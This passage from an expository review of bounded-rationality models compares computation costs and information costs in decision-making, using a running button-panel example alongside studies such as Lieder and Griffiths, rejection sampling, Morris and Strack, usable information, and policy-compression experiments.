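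Lieder and Griffiths avoid the problem of endless reflection by proposing that evolution, learning and development have already found good procedures for most decisions, so the person only has to run one. Because experience is limited, they require only that a procedure do well on average across the environments the person might plausibly face. Someone who follows it will sometimes decide too hastily and sometimes overthink. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to people who are still adapting to a new environment. This includes anyone using an unfamiliar panel for the first time, so the threshold of 1/9 is a better guide to how an experienced user behaves than to how a new one does.

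The method can also derive rules of thumb that earlier researchers had to assume, such as Simon's satisficing. Satisficing is the best procedure available in some problems where information is costly, including the panel when c is below 1/9. Lieder and Griffiths also describe a computer search for good ways to choose between bets with hidden payoffs. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best procedure was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. Researchers had not described this rule before, and people used it in a later experiment.

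### Samples, steps and memory

Models differ in which resource has a cost. In one group, the cost depends on the number of samples, each of which is a single imagined outcome drawn from the person's beliefs. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that people often seem to decide after one or a few samples, even when their behaviour resembles ideal statistical reasoning in other ways.

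Suppose someone believes, accurately, that the left-hand road has a 70% chance of being the correct one. If they imagine one outcome and follow it, they go left 70% of the time and choose the correct road 58% of the time. If they imagine three outcomes and follow the majority, they choose correctly only 61% of the time. Always going left would be correct 70% of the time, but they would need a great many imagined outcomes to match that reliably.

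Extra samples bring small gains and use time that could go to the next decision. Lieder and Griffiths report Vul and colleagues' main result, that a person who wants to earn the most over a long series of decisions should use a single sample if carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it. The best number of samples rises with the stakes. Choosing after one sample produces probability matching, in which people choose each option about as often as they expect it to be right.

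A limited number of mental steps can also bias people in a particular direction. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which someone estimates a number by repeatedly adjusting an initial guess. Each adjustment takes time, so it is sensible to stop while the initial guess still influences the estimate. The estimates are then biased towards the initial guess, as people's estimates are in experiments on anchoring.

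Sampling does not help at the unlabelled panel. Someone who considers all 16 buttons equally likely can imagine any number of outcomes without learning anything about the wiring, so they need a computation that uses the diagram.

A second group of models assigns a computation cost to steps of search. Someone planning several moves ahead has to decide which sequences to explore and how far to follow them. If every move offers 16 choices, there are 16 sequences of one move, 256 of two and 4,096 of three. Deep planning therefore looks much less demanding in a model that assigns a fixed cost to each level of depth than in one that assigns a cost to each sequence, unless the person can dismiss most sequences without examining them.

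A person who can look only two moves ahead will ignore a prize three moves away, however large it is, unless there is some sign of it within those two moves. The Boltzmann rule doesn't predict this mistake, because under it a larger prize always makes the right choice more likely. Some models add the one-step-ahead rule to describe how people decide whether to continue a search, a proposal Lieder and Griffiths credit to Gabaix and Laibson. This rule would lead people to give up too early on problems like the panel, where the first step achieves little by itself.

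Memory is the third resource, and models can represent its limits without adding a cost. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who stores everything they see and do. At each step, every stored observation of an important object has a probability θ of being replaced by a default value. The person then applies Bayes' rule to what remains in memory, as if it were an accurate record. Because old memories can change, the person has to recalculate their beliefs from the whole record at each step.

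The person acts on these beliefs using the Boltzmann rule, with a policy learned for their own rate of forgetting. Their actions are therefore reasonable given what they believe, but can look irrational to someone who knows the facts.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model on simulated people in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom indicates which of the two arms at the top leads to the reward, and the reward shrinks with every step taken. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the simulated people look at the object once and go straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, they look for longer, which stores more copies of the observation. At θ = 0.7, they set off, forget what they saw and go back to check. At θ = 1, looking is useless, so they pick an arm at random without visiting the room.

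Looking longer makes the person more likely to remember an observation. At θ = 0.4, a single observation has a 0.6³, or 22%, chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting. If the person looks three times in a row, the chance that at least one observation survives is 37% after the latest has been through three rounds. The extra looks take time, so the memory limit adds steps in this maze.

Forgetting would affect the unlabelled panel similarly. Someone who cannot remember which buttons they have inspected, and picks one at random each time, needs an average of 16 inspections to find coffee instead of 8.44. Searching until they find it is then better than guessing immediately only if c is below about 0.06. A notepad would raise the threshold back to 0.11 without making any inspection faster.

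Zhu and colleagues used forgetting as an example, but their method allows other memory processes. They designed the method for AI assistants that must infer a user's limits from behaviour, but so far the only evidence that θ describes people is that the simulated paths look plausible.

### Freedom to choose the operations

The main objection to computation costs is that the modeller chooses both the mind's operations and the cost of each one. With enough freedom in these choices, the modeller could explain almost any behaviour as the best use of some set of resources.

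The panel shows how this can happen. Suppose someone with c = 0.15 searches until they find coffee. If they can only trace one button's wire at a time, this is a mistake, because c is above 1/9. But if the diagram grouped the wires in bundles, one inspection could show which half of the remaining buttons contains the right one. Four inspections would then always be enough, and searching would be worthwhile for any c below 15/64, or about 0.23. A modeller who adds this operation would therefore count the same behaviour as optimal.

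Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raise this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (this is Chris Sims, not the economist) object that the theory does not restrict what researchers can count as a limit. Researchers use time in one area, memory in another and the number of variables in a third, which makes it easy to invent an explanation for each result. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would measure limits in every area as the capacity of an information channel. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argues instead that this method could not prove that people use their resources optimally, even if they did. In his view, the method's successes show only that the assumption is useful.

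Lieder and Griffiths accept Rahnev's point. They say they assume optimality to search through the endless possible mechanisms, and that the method can be useful even if people are only roughly rational. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) take a similar view of their own approach, in which the optimality assumption is "maintained (but not tested)". When a prediction fails, they revise their account of the person's limits. That is a reasonable way to look for mechanisms, but it means a good fit is weak evidence that people make the best use of their minds.

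Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should independently measure the limits they choose, or test them afterwards. They say that researchers who have to estimate a limit from behaviour should judge the model by how well it predicts results it was not built to explain. Lieder and Griffiths agree that channel capacity could be a common language for limits on what the mind represents. But they argue that some limits concern how much computation a person can do with a representation they already have, and that a shortage of time is different from a small working memory. The wiring diagram supports this argument, because a person who can see the whole diagram may still need a long time to use it.

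Their reply is good advice, but it describes what researchers should do more than what they have done. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that mental limits are difficult to measure and that researchers often have to estimate them by fitting models to data. Modellers have similar freedom with information costs, but a computation cost refers to steps that someone might be able to observe and time.

For a panel with m buttons, inspecting them one by one is worthwhile if c is below 2/(m + 2), which is 0.20 for 8 buttons and 0.11 for 16. A researcher could estimate c separately, for example from what people would pay to avoid tracing a single wire, and then use it to predict which panels they will search. Someone with c = 0.15 should search the 8-button panel and guess on the 16-button one. If each inspection rules out half the remaining buttons, they should search both, and a 32-button panel as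 well.

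## Can one kind of cost be converted into the other?

A simple search procedure produces exactly the choice probabilities of the information model. If people choose this way, a cost per bit might be a computation cost in different units. Ortega and colleagues build their theory around this procedure, which statisticians call rejection sampling. The person draws an option at random from their default policy and works out its utility. They accept it with probability

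exp(β(U(a) − Umax)),

where Umax is the utility of the best option. If they reject the option, they draw again, and they act on the first one they accept.

A draw means picking a button at random, then reading its label at the labelled panel or tracing its wire at the unlabelled one. At either panel, the person always accepts the coffee button. At β = 3, they also accept any other button e⁻³, or about 5%, of the time.

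### How many draws a choice takes

The chance that a single draw produces option a, and that the person accepts it, is

p0(a) · exp(β(U(a) − Umax)).

This is proportional to p0(a) · exp(βU(a)), so the first option the person accepts follows the choice rule of the information model. Adding up over the options gives the chance r that any one draw ends the search:

r = Σ p0(a) · exp(β(U(a) − Umax)) = Z / exp(βUmax),

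where Z is the sum that normalises the choice rule. The draws are independent, so the expected number of them is 1/r. This equals the largest factor by which deliberation raises the probability of any option:

expected draws = exp(βUmax) / Z = max over a of p*(a) / p0(a).

On a 16-button panel with β = 3, the probability of pressing the coffee button rises from 1/16 to 57%. This is a factor of 9.2, so the person needs 9.2 draws on average. The table lists the draws alongside the bits given earlier.

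| β | Bits of departure from the default | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 3.93 | 15.9 |

These are averages, and some searches take much longer. At β = 3, it takes 26 draws to have a 95% chance of finishing.

This is the best argument for treating the two costs as one. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't distinguish a person who searches like this from one who faces an information cost of 1/β per nat. The searcher doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem or look at every option. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of options either, as long as good ones remain equally common, so duplicating every button on the panel wouldn't make the search longer.

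### A price per bit and a price per draw

Taking the logarithm of the expected number of draws shows how it relates to the bits:

log₂(expected draws) = bits + 1.44 · β · (Umax − average utility).

At β = 3, the bits contribute 1.34 and the second term contributes 1.85. The total is about 3.2, so the choice needs about 2³·², or 9.2, draws. The second term is never negative, so a choice that takes k bits needs at least 2ᵏ draws.

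If the person always finds the right button, the second term vanishes and the number of draws is exactly 2ᵏ, so each extra bit doubles the draws. This takes 4 bits and 16 draws on a panel with 16 buttons, and 10 bits and 1,024 draws on a panel with 1,024. On a single panel, the number of draws grows less regularly as β rises, because the second term grows and then shrinks while the bits keep increasing. Going from β = 1 to β = 2 adds 0.39 bits and 2.8 draws, whereas going from β = 5 to β = 8 adds 0.73 bits but only 1.4 draws.

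A constant cost per bit therefore can't be equivalent to a constant cost per draw. At 0.05 per bit, finding the right button with certainty costs 0.20 on the 16-button panel and 0.50 on the 1,024-button panel. At 0.05 per draw, the same search costs 0.80 on the smaller panel and about 51 on the larger.

The two prices also lead to different behaviour on the same panel. Suppose the person pays c per draw and can choose their own β. If p is their chance of success, they expect to make 16p draws, so the net value of the decision is

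p − 16pc = p(1 − 16c).

If c is below 1/16, the net value rises with p, so it is best to hold out for the coffee button; if c is above 1/16, it is best to accept the first button drawn. No intermediate β is better than both extremes. Subtracting c for each draw therefore produces the same kind of jump as the inspection model, even though the person is using the procedure that reproduces the information model's smooth curve.

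Ortega and colleagues treat the cost of a search as proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so going from 1 draw to 2 costs as much as going from 512 to 1,024. That is hard to believe of someone reading labels one at a time, but it would make more sense for a mind that can examine many options at once. Ortega and colleagues note that a parallel search can find the best of N options in a time proportional to log N, although it still has to inspect all N.

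The number of draws also depends on details that don't affect the choice probabilities. To use the acceptance rule, the person needs to know how good the best option is. If they overestimate it, they still choose correctly just as often but reject more draws. Someone with β = 3 who believes the best button is worth 2, when it is worth 1, makes 184 draws instead of 9.2. The information cost is 1.34 bits in both cases.

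Real people would also remember which buttons they had rejected. If the person in the example never draws the same button twice, their success rate rises from 57% to 70% and they need only 6.7 draws on average, but they no longer follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Someone who has just learned that a button doesn't make coffee also has no good reason to press it, since any untried button would be a better guess. Rejection sampling therefore proves that some step-by-step procedure matches the information model, but a sensible person wouldn't use it on this panel.

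### Decisions as small transfers of probability

In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) look for what all such procedures have in common. They treat a decision as a series of very small steps, called elementary computations, that each make the person slightly less uncertain about what to do. In the simplest case, the person begins with the same probability for every option, and each step moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Economists call the reverse operation a Pigou–Dalton transfer, in which a richer person gives money to a poorer one, which reduces inequality.

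One set of choice probabilities is more certain than another if a series of elementary computations leads from the second to the first, up to a relabeling of the options. Gottwald and Braun accept as a cost any function that increases with every such step. Negative Shannon entropy meets this condition, as do the negatives of other uncertainty measures, including the Rényi and Tsallis entropies. So does any sum Σ f(p(a)) where f is strictly convex. For defaults that are not uniform, the corresponding family is the f-divergences, which include KL divergence.

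These costs can rank two choices differently by effort. Suppose that, on a panel of 16 buttons, Ana presses the coffee button half the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 15. Ben picks at random from four buttons that include the coffee button. Ben's choice takes 2 bits and Ana's takes 1.05. But if the cost is the sum of the squared probabilities, Ana's is slightly higher, at 0.267 compared with Ben's 0.250. No series of elementary computations turns either choice into the other, so the general principle does not determine which is harder.

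KL divergence is special because the total is the same however the person divides up the decision, the property that Ortega and Braun took as an axiom. For f-divergences in general, dividing a decision into stages can lower the total cost but never raise it. The divergence based on squares, Σ p(a)²/p0(a) − 1, shows how large the saving can be:

- choosing one button from 16 in a single step costs 15;
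- choosing one of four groups and then one of its four buttons costs 3 + 3 = 6;
- halving the panel four times costs 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL divergence may represent the lowest processing cost that any strategy could achieve, rather than the effort a particular person makes. They also say that how uncertainty relates to resources depends on the process, and give searching a list as an example. Someone who has to check entries one by one needs far more steps than someone with a sorted list, who can rule out half of the remaining entries with each comparison.

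Economists have also extended the usual method of solving these problems from mutual information to a broader family of costs, called f-information (*Modeling information acquisition*, 2025). The paper suggests that the main appeal of mutual information may be that it keeps the mathematics manageable.

### Costs that come from gathering evidence

Another approach is to start with a cost of time and work out the information cost it implies. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald studied the problem of deciding when to stop watching a noisy signal if every moment of watching has a cost. For example, a panel might have two buttons and a flickering needle that drifts, on average, towards the button that makes coffee.

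Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, calculated the expected cost of reaching any given set of final beliefs. If each second of watching costs the same, and q is the person's final probability that the left button is the right one, the expected cost is proportional to the average increase in

L(q) = q · ln[q/(1 − q)] + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/q].

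This differs from the reduction in entropy, as some calculated values show for a person who starts at 50%.

| How sure the person becomes | Watching time, compared with reaching 90% | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| 100% | unlimited | 1 |

In bits, going from 99% to certainty costs very little. With a needle that never stops flickering, certainty would take for ever.

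Morris and Strack also worked out what each second of watching must cost to produce the entropy cost. It must be proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability the person assigns to one of the two possibilities, so it falls as the person becomes surer. A second of watching when q is 99% would have to cost about 1/25 as much as when q is 50%. They think this could describe some kinds of mental processing, but find it less natural when someone has to gather evidence physically.

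With more than two possibilities, the cost depends on how far apart they are. The time needed to distinguish two possibilities is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their average signals. If the signal is proportional to the number of balls in a display, telling 49 from 51 takes 1,600 times as long as telling 10 from 90 with the same confidence. Sampling therefore explains a difference in cost that mutual information does not capture.

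In Hébert and Woodford's (2019) *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, the person can choose any kind of evidence at each moment, instead of watching one needle. A limit χ restricts how fast their beliefs can change, as measured by some divergence, and each second of delay costs κ. If the person doesn't discount the future, then under fairly general conditions their choice probabilities are the same as in a model without time where each unit of information costs κ/χ. If the divergence is KL divergence, the information measure in that model is mutual information.

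Here one kind of cost can be converted into the other. Suppose one of 16 buttons makes coffee, each is equally likely to be the right one, delay costs 0.1 of a coffee per second, and the person can take in 0.3 nats per second. Information then costs ⅓ of a coffee per nat, so β = 3. On average, the person takes 3.1 seconds and presses the right button 57% of the time. If the cost of delay doubles, β falls to 1.5. A modeller could predict that change from the cost of delay, but would have to estimate β again if they used the original information model.

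Hébert and Woodford show that their approach can justify any sufficiently smooth member of a wide class of information costs, so the result doesn't favour mutual information. Each cost in the class is the average increase in some convex function of the person's beliefs, from the starting belief to the final one. The cost depends on the choice of divergence, and the theory doesn't specify which divergence describes people.

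Different patterns of thinking can also produce the same choices. In one version of the model, beliefs drift gradually towards a decision, while in another they jump to it. The two versions can predict the same choice frequencies but different response times. With two options and beliefs that jump, the earliest responses may all be for the same option, with a mixture appearing only after a certain time. Response times could therefore distinguish models that predict the same choices.

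In *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, Bloedel and Zhong (2020) ask which information costs could remain after a person has found the least costly way to learn something in stages. If a two-stage plan would produce the same information at a lower cost, a sensible person would use it, and the original cost would overstate what they incur. Under certain regularity conditions, no cost that ignores the person's prior beliefs passes this test. Even if each experiment has a fixed cost, the total depends on those beliefs, because someone who already expects a particular answer can often stop sooner.

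Bloedel and Zhong single out two of the costs that pass. Under similar conditions, mutual information is the only one of these costs that adds nothing for distinctions a person can ignore. For example, if someone cares only whether a button makes coffee, the cost is the same whether the other buttons all have one function or have 15 different ones. Under the second cost, which they call Total Information, two independent experiments together cost the sum of their separate costs. When there are two possibilities that are equally hard to tell apart in either direction, Total Information is the same as Morris and Strack's cost of watching the needle. Bloedel and Zhong propose mutual information as the ideal cost of processing existing information, and Total Information as the ideal cost of producing new information.

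They also point out that the link between mutual information and yes-or-no questions of equal cost is only approximate, because nobody can ask a fraction of a question. Finding one button out of three takes 1.67 questions on average, although the answer contains only 1.58 bits. The gap closes if the person can solve many problems together, with questions that each cover several problems at once.

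### The same bits with different work

All these conversions depend on what the person can do in one step. At the unlabelled panel, someone who can ask whether the coffee button is in a given half of the remaining buttons will find it in four questions. Someone who can trace only one wire at a time needs 8.44 inspections on average. Both start equally uncertain and finish certain, so both gain 4 bits.

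Each question yields 1 bit, while each inspection yields 0.47 bits on average over the whole search. A modeller who knew the procedure could use these rates to convert between bits and steps on this panel.

The rates do not carry over to other panels. With 1,024 buttons, halving takes 10 questions, while tracing single wires takes an average of about 512 inspections. A researcher who estimated the number of inspections per bit from people tracing wires on the 16-button panel would expect a full search of the 1,024-button panel to take 2.5 times as many inspections, but it takes 61 times as many. The estimate of 2.5 times would be correct for people who can halve the panel.

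Bits also don't measure the work of calculation. Suppose someone learns that 8,051 is the product of two primes and has to find them. The number determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense no uncertainty remains. Yet a person who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find that 8,051 is 83 times 97, while checking that answer takes one multiplication.

The wiring diagram poses the same problem. Policy complexity does assign a cost to the choice of button, because a person who always presses the correct one must act differently for different diagrams. If each of the 16 buttons is equally likely to be correct, the mutual information between diagram and action is 4 bits. It is 4 bits whether the wires run straight or form a tangle that takes an hour to follow, because the measure records how much of the diagram's content affects the action, not the work needed to extract it.

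A modeller could fit the data from the tangled diagram by giving it a separate cost per bit, but would still not know what cost to set for the next diagram.

### Information for a limited observer

Some researchers have instead redefined information to account for what an observer can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. Such a message is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it, but in Shannon's theory it can still carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

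Their definition starts with a family 𝒱 of predictors that the observer can use. Each predictor turns an observation X into probabilities for the thing to be predicted, Y. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these predictors can achieve:

H𝒱(Y|X) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)].

Usable information is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y|X).

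If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. With a smaller family of predictors, processing an observation can make more of its information about Y usable, as decryption does, though it can never add to the observation's mutual information with Y. It may also be much easier to predict Y from X than X from Y.

On the unlabelled panel, X is the wiring diagram and Y is the position of the coffee button. If 𝒱 contains the predictors that make at most n inspections, the usable information is

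4 − [(16 − n)/16] · log₂(16 − n) for n up to 15.

This turns an inference budget into bits. The table compares it with the usable information for someone who can halve the panel.

| Inference budget (n) | Usable bits when tracing single wires | Usable bits when halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.50 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.50 | 4 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |

If someone traces all the wires once and labels the buttons, later users can read the same 4 bits at a glance. The labels don't increase the mutual information, because they contain nothing that wasn't already in the diagram.

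The definition requires the modeller to specify 𝒱 in advance. For this panel, that means deciding which operations the person can perform and how many they have time for. A model with computation costs requires the same decisions. Usable information also sets a limit rather than a cost, so it measures the value of a budget in bits but doesn't predict how much of the budget the person will choose to use.

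In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace the list of predictors with a time limit. Among the programs that can finish in time, they look for the one that gives the shortest description of some data, counting both the length of the program and the bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the "epiplexity", which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

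Under this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. In Shannon's theory, the string contains no more information than the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to a practical amount of computation, the string contains almost as much information as a truly random one of the same length. Nearly all of this information is entropy rather than epiplexity, since the observer can't find any pattern to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

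One of their experiments measured how computation grows with the number of missing bits. They trained a language model on rows of 32 binary cells, which a fixed rule had updated four times. The model was given the starting row with h cells hidden and had to predict the final row. Its average prediction error settled at h bits, one for each hidden cell. But the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were trying all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells. The number of draws in rejection sampling grows with bits in the same way, but this experiment describes the training of a neural network, not human thought.

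Two people who gain the same number of usable bits can still differ in how well they choose. Someone who makes eight inspections at the unlabelled panel gains 2.5 bits on average and presses the right button 56% of the time. Someone who could get 2.5 bits from any evidence they liked would be right 80% of the time. The person tracing wires cannot choose which bits they get, and half the time they learn only that eight of the buttons do not make coffee.

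## Do people behave as if they paid per bit?

If people accept less reward in order to use fewer bits of information, the wrong keys they press should tend to be ones they often press in other situations. This tendency should get stronger when they have less time. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, looked for this pattern in 200 online participants, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures.

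In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, so its key became the most common response. The other two pictures each had one good key and two poor ones, and the poor keys were equally unlikely to earn a reward. When people pressed a poor key, they favoured the one that was most common overall. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two pictures, and absent when all three pictures appeared equally often.

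In the second task, one key was right for all three pictures, but two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations. Policy compression predicts a preference in both tasks. The plain Boltzmann rule predicts none because it gives equal probabilities to keys of equal value, and a rival model that combines learning from rewards with a limited working memory also predicts none.

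However, people compressed their policies much less than they could have. Pressing the shared key every time would have earned every reward at zero bits, so anyone who knew the rewards and paid anything per bit should have done so. Policy complexity was only 0.2 standard deviations lower than in a comparison condition where each picture had its own key. This may be partly because people were still learning, as they saw each picture only 30 times. Lai and Gershman also acknowledge that most participants earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have, and that some repetition may have other causes, such as motor habits.

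### Bits and seconds

Policy compression can also predict how long people take to respond. Suppose the mind stores each action as a string of binary digits and saves digits by giving common actions shorter strings. For example, if someone takes one action half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, the strings could be 0, 10 and 11. If the mind reads these digits at a constant rate, response times should rise linearly with policy complexity.

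In the third task, Lai and Gershman cut the deadline for each response from two seconds to one. Policy complexity and average reward both fell by about half a standard deviation. The same key was best for two of the three pictures, and under time pressure people pressed it more often for the third picture, where it was wrong. They were no more likely to press the second-best key for the other two pictures. Across people, response time and policy complexity correlated at between 0.51 and 0.67 in every task and condition, whereas both rival models predict a negative correlation.

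These results are better evidence of a link between bits and time than of a particular mechanism. People who try harder probably take longer and also pay more attention to the pictures, which would produce the same correlation. The rival models don't account for deadlines, so they could not have predicted their effects. The preference for common keys is stronger evidence of a mechanism, because only policy compression predicts it among the models that Lai and Gershman compared.

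Reading digits one by one is also a computation, so if every bit takes the same time to use, a cost per bit and a cost per step make the same predictions in these tasks.

### Considering only some of the keys

With more actions to choose from, people may not consider them all. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) gave participants six pictures and seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one picture and lost 0.18 points for the other five. The seventh, a safe key, always earned 0.2 points. Participants had 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds to respond, depending on the block, and lost 1 point if they were too slow. Liu and Gershman recruited 101 people and analysed the 75 who rarely missed the deadline.

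With longer deadlines, people used more bits, pressed more of the seven keys and earned more. Many never used all seven, even though Liu and Gershman had told them which key was best for each picture.

An information cost alone doesn't explain why someone would use only three or four keys. A calculation with these rewards shows that a person with a fixed price per bit should press the safe key every time if β is below about 1.4, and should ignore it and use the other six equally often if β is higher. A hard limit on bits could lead someone to mix the safe key with the other six, but it would give them no reason to favor a few of the six.

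Liu and Gershman suggest that people first pick a set of actions to consider and then find a good policy within that set. Someone who considers k actions can use at most log₂ k bits. At the labelled panel, a person who considers four of the 16 buttons can use at most 2 bits. If the coffee button isn't one of the four, they will never get coffee, however small the penalty per bit.

In simulations, Liu and Gershman compared ways of choosing the set of actions to consider. Favouring actions with a high average value across situations worked well when the person used few bits and considered few actions. With almost no bits, the best policy is to take the action with the highest average value every time, so including that action in the set matters most.

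Subsampling therefore keeps the bit-based account but adds a computation step before it. Liu and Gershman describe the addition as a small move towards a "more algorithmic account". Their experiment doesn't show how much computation this step takes. The number of keys someone presses only indirectly measures how many they considered, since they might consider a key and reject it. When the analysis controlled for policy complexity, the number of keys had little effect on response time, and this effect was no longer statistically significant under a different rule for counting keys.

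The number of keys people used correlated with their policy complexity at 0.67. Some of this is automatic, because using more keys raises the maximum possible complexity, but people also came closer to that maximum as they used more keys. It is still unclear whether considering actions and telling situations apart use the same mental resource.

Neither limit explains why 13 participants averaged no more than 0.15 points per trial, when pressing only the safe key would have earned 0.2. Most of them used six or seven keys but very few bits. Liu and Gershman think they may have remembered the rewards badly. An assistant that modelled these people as limited in bits would wrongly expect them to rely on the safe key.

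### The rising price of a bit

Most models with an information cost assume that every bit costs the same. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) tested this assumption in four experiments with 468 participants in all. People learned which key to press for each picture. The experiments varied the delay between trials, the number of pictures or the size of the reward.

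Bits take time, so Liu and colleagues had to separate the cost of time from any further mental cost. In their model, a person chooses the policy complexity I that maximises

[V(I) − cost(I)] / [RT(I) + delay].

Here V(I) is the highest average reward anyone can earn with I bits, RT(I) is the response time, and the delay is the wait before the next trial. If the delay is short, a slow response takes up time in which the person could have earned more rewards, so they should use fewer bits.

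People did use fewer bits when delays were short, and more when there were more pictures or larger rewards. But they consistently used fewer bits than would have earned them the most reward per second, which suggests that bits have a cost besides time. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of this cost: zero, proportional to I, and quadratic, which adds a term in I². In the table, higher scores mean better predictions of data that were not used to fit the model.

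| What varied | Participants | No mental cost | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between trials | 97 | −404 | 134 | 162 |
| Number of pictures (2, 4 or 6) | 99 | −418 | −142 | −105 |
| Number of pictures (2, 6 or 7) | 153 | −862 | −256 | −222 |
| Size of reward | 119 | −520 | −276 | −149 |

The quadratic cost did best in all four experiments, so each extra bit seems to cost more than the last. Most of the improvement, though, came from including any cost at all. Adding a linear cost raised the scores by 244 to 606 points, and allowing the cost to curve added another 28 to 127.

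The largest gain from the curve is the least reliable. In the experiment on rewards, the larger payment was 100 times the smaller. The smaller was so low that a rational person would have made no effort, but people made an effort anyway. To fit this behaviour, Liu and colleagues assumed that a correct answer felt 75% as valuable in the low-reward condition as in the high-reward one. They also chose the cost models after collecting the data and tested only three shapes. The evidence is therefore better for a rising cost per bit than for a quadratic cost in particular.

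If the price per bit rises with the number of bits used, a larger reward improves performance less than at a fixed price but more than under a hard limit. On the 16-button panel, the person with β = 3 succeeds 57% of the time. Doubling the reward raises that rate to 96% at a fixed price per bit and leaves it unchanged under a hard limit. If the price of the next bit is instead proportional to the number already used, and equals the fixed price at 1.34 bits, the calculated success rate rises to 74%.

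The price per bit might also differ between people and activities. Lai and Gershman found that a person's policy complexity in one task correlated with their policy complexity in another (0.43 to 0.57), so an assistant could learn something about a user's limits from a different task. They also mention evidence that people sometimes prefer complex policies in games without explicit rewards, perhaps because such policies give them more control. A model with a positive price for every bit would not capture this preference.

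### Tests of rational inattention

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, the economists Dean and Neligh (2018) tested information costs on perception. They showed people a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did. Mistakes therefore came mostly from people's reluctance to spend time and effort looking.

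Dean and Neligh's first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention to the options available. The 28 participants knew there were either 49 or 51 red balls. They chose between a sure 50 points and an option that paid slightly more than this with 51 red balls and less with 49. Points increased their chance of winning a cash prize. With 51 red balls, participants chose the second option only 28% of the time, even though it was better. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worth looking more closely, and people who did so sometimes found that the second option was best. Participants now chose the second option 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls. If attention were fixed, adding a third option could not have made them choose the second more often.

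In the second experiment, 52 people had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Their accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The general theory of rational inattention is only that people weigh the benefits of attention against some cost. If it holds, people in this task should make sensible use of what they learn, and their accuracy should never fall as the reward rises. The behavior of 81% of participants did not significantly violate either condition. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that this is an undemanding test.

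The more specific versions of the theory did worse. Accuracy should not have risen at all under a hard limit on bits, and it should have risen much faster under a fixed price per bit. Someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points has odds of about 2 to 1. For 40 points, a reward eight times as large, the Boltzmann rule raises these odds to the eighth power, which gives an accuracy of 99.7%. Actual accuracy was 71%. Measured in bits, performance rose from about 0.09 to 0.19 as the reward increased 19-fold.

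Averaging over people with different costs could make accuracy appear to rise more slowly with rewards than it does for individuals. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than it would under a fixed price per bit, and in 8 it rose significantly more.

The model fits the data much better if the cost grows faster than the number of bits. Dean and Neligh estimated that in this experiment it grows with roughly the fourth power of mutual information. Liu and colleagues also found faster-than-proportional growth, but estimated a different rate.

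A third experiment, with 54 people, tested when people stop looking. Under mutual information and some related costs, each person looks until they reach a certain level of confidence, so someone who starts above that level should choose without looking. Dean and Neligh estimated each person's level when two numbers of red balls were equally likely, then made one number more likely from the start. Among people whose starting confidence was now above their level, about 30% always chose the likelier option, compared with at most 13% of the rest. The difference was in the predicted direction, but most of the people who were predicted to stop looking did not.

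People may also misjudge their own costs. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much people would pay to make a task easier. The amount rose with the reward for accuracy, but by less than it would have if people understood their own costs. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the bias. The general theory therefore predicts which way people will adjust their attention better than it predicts whether they will adjust it by the right amount.

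### When situations look alike

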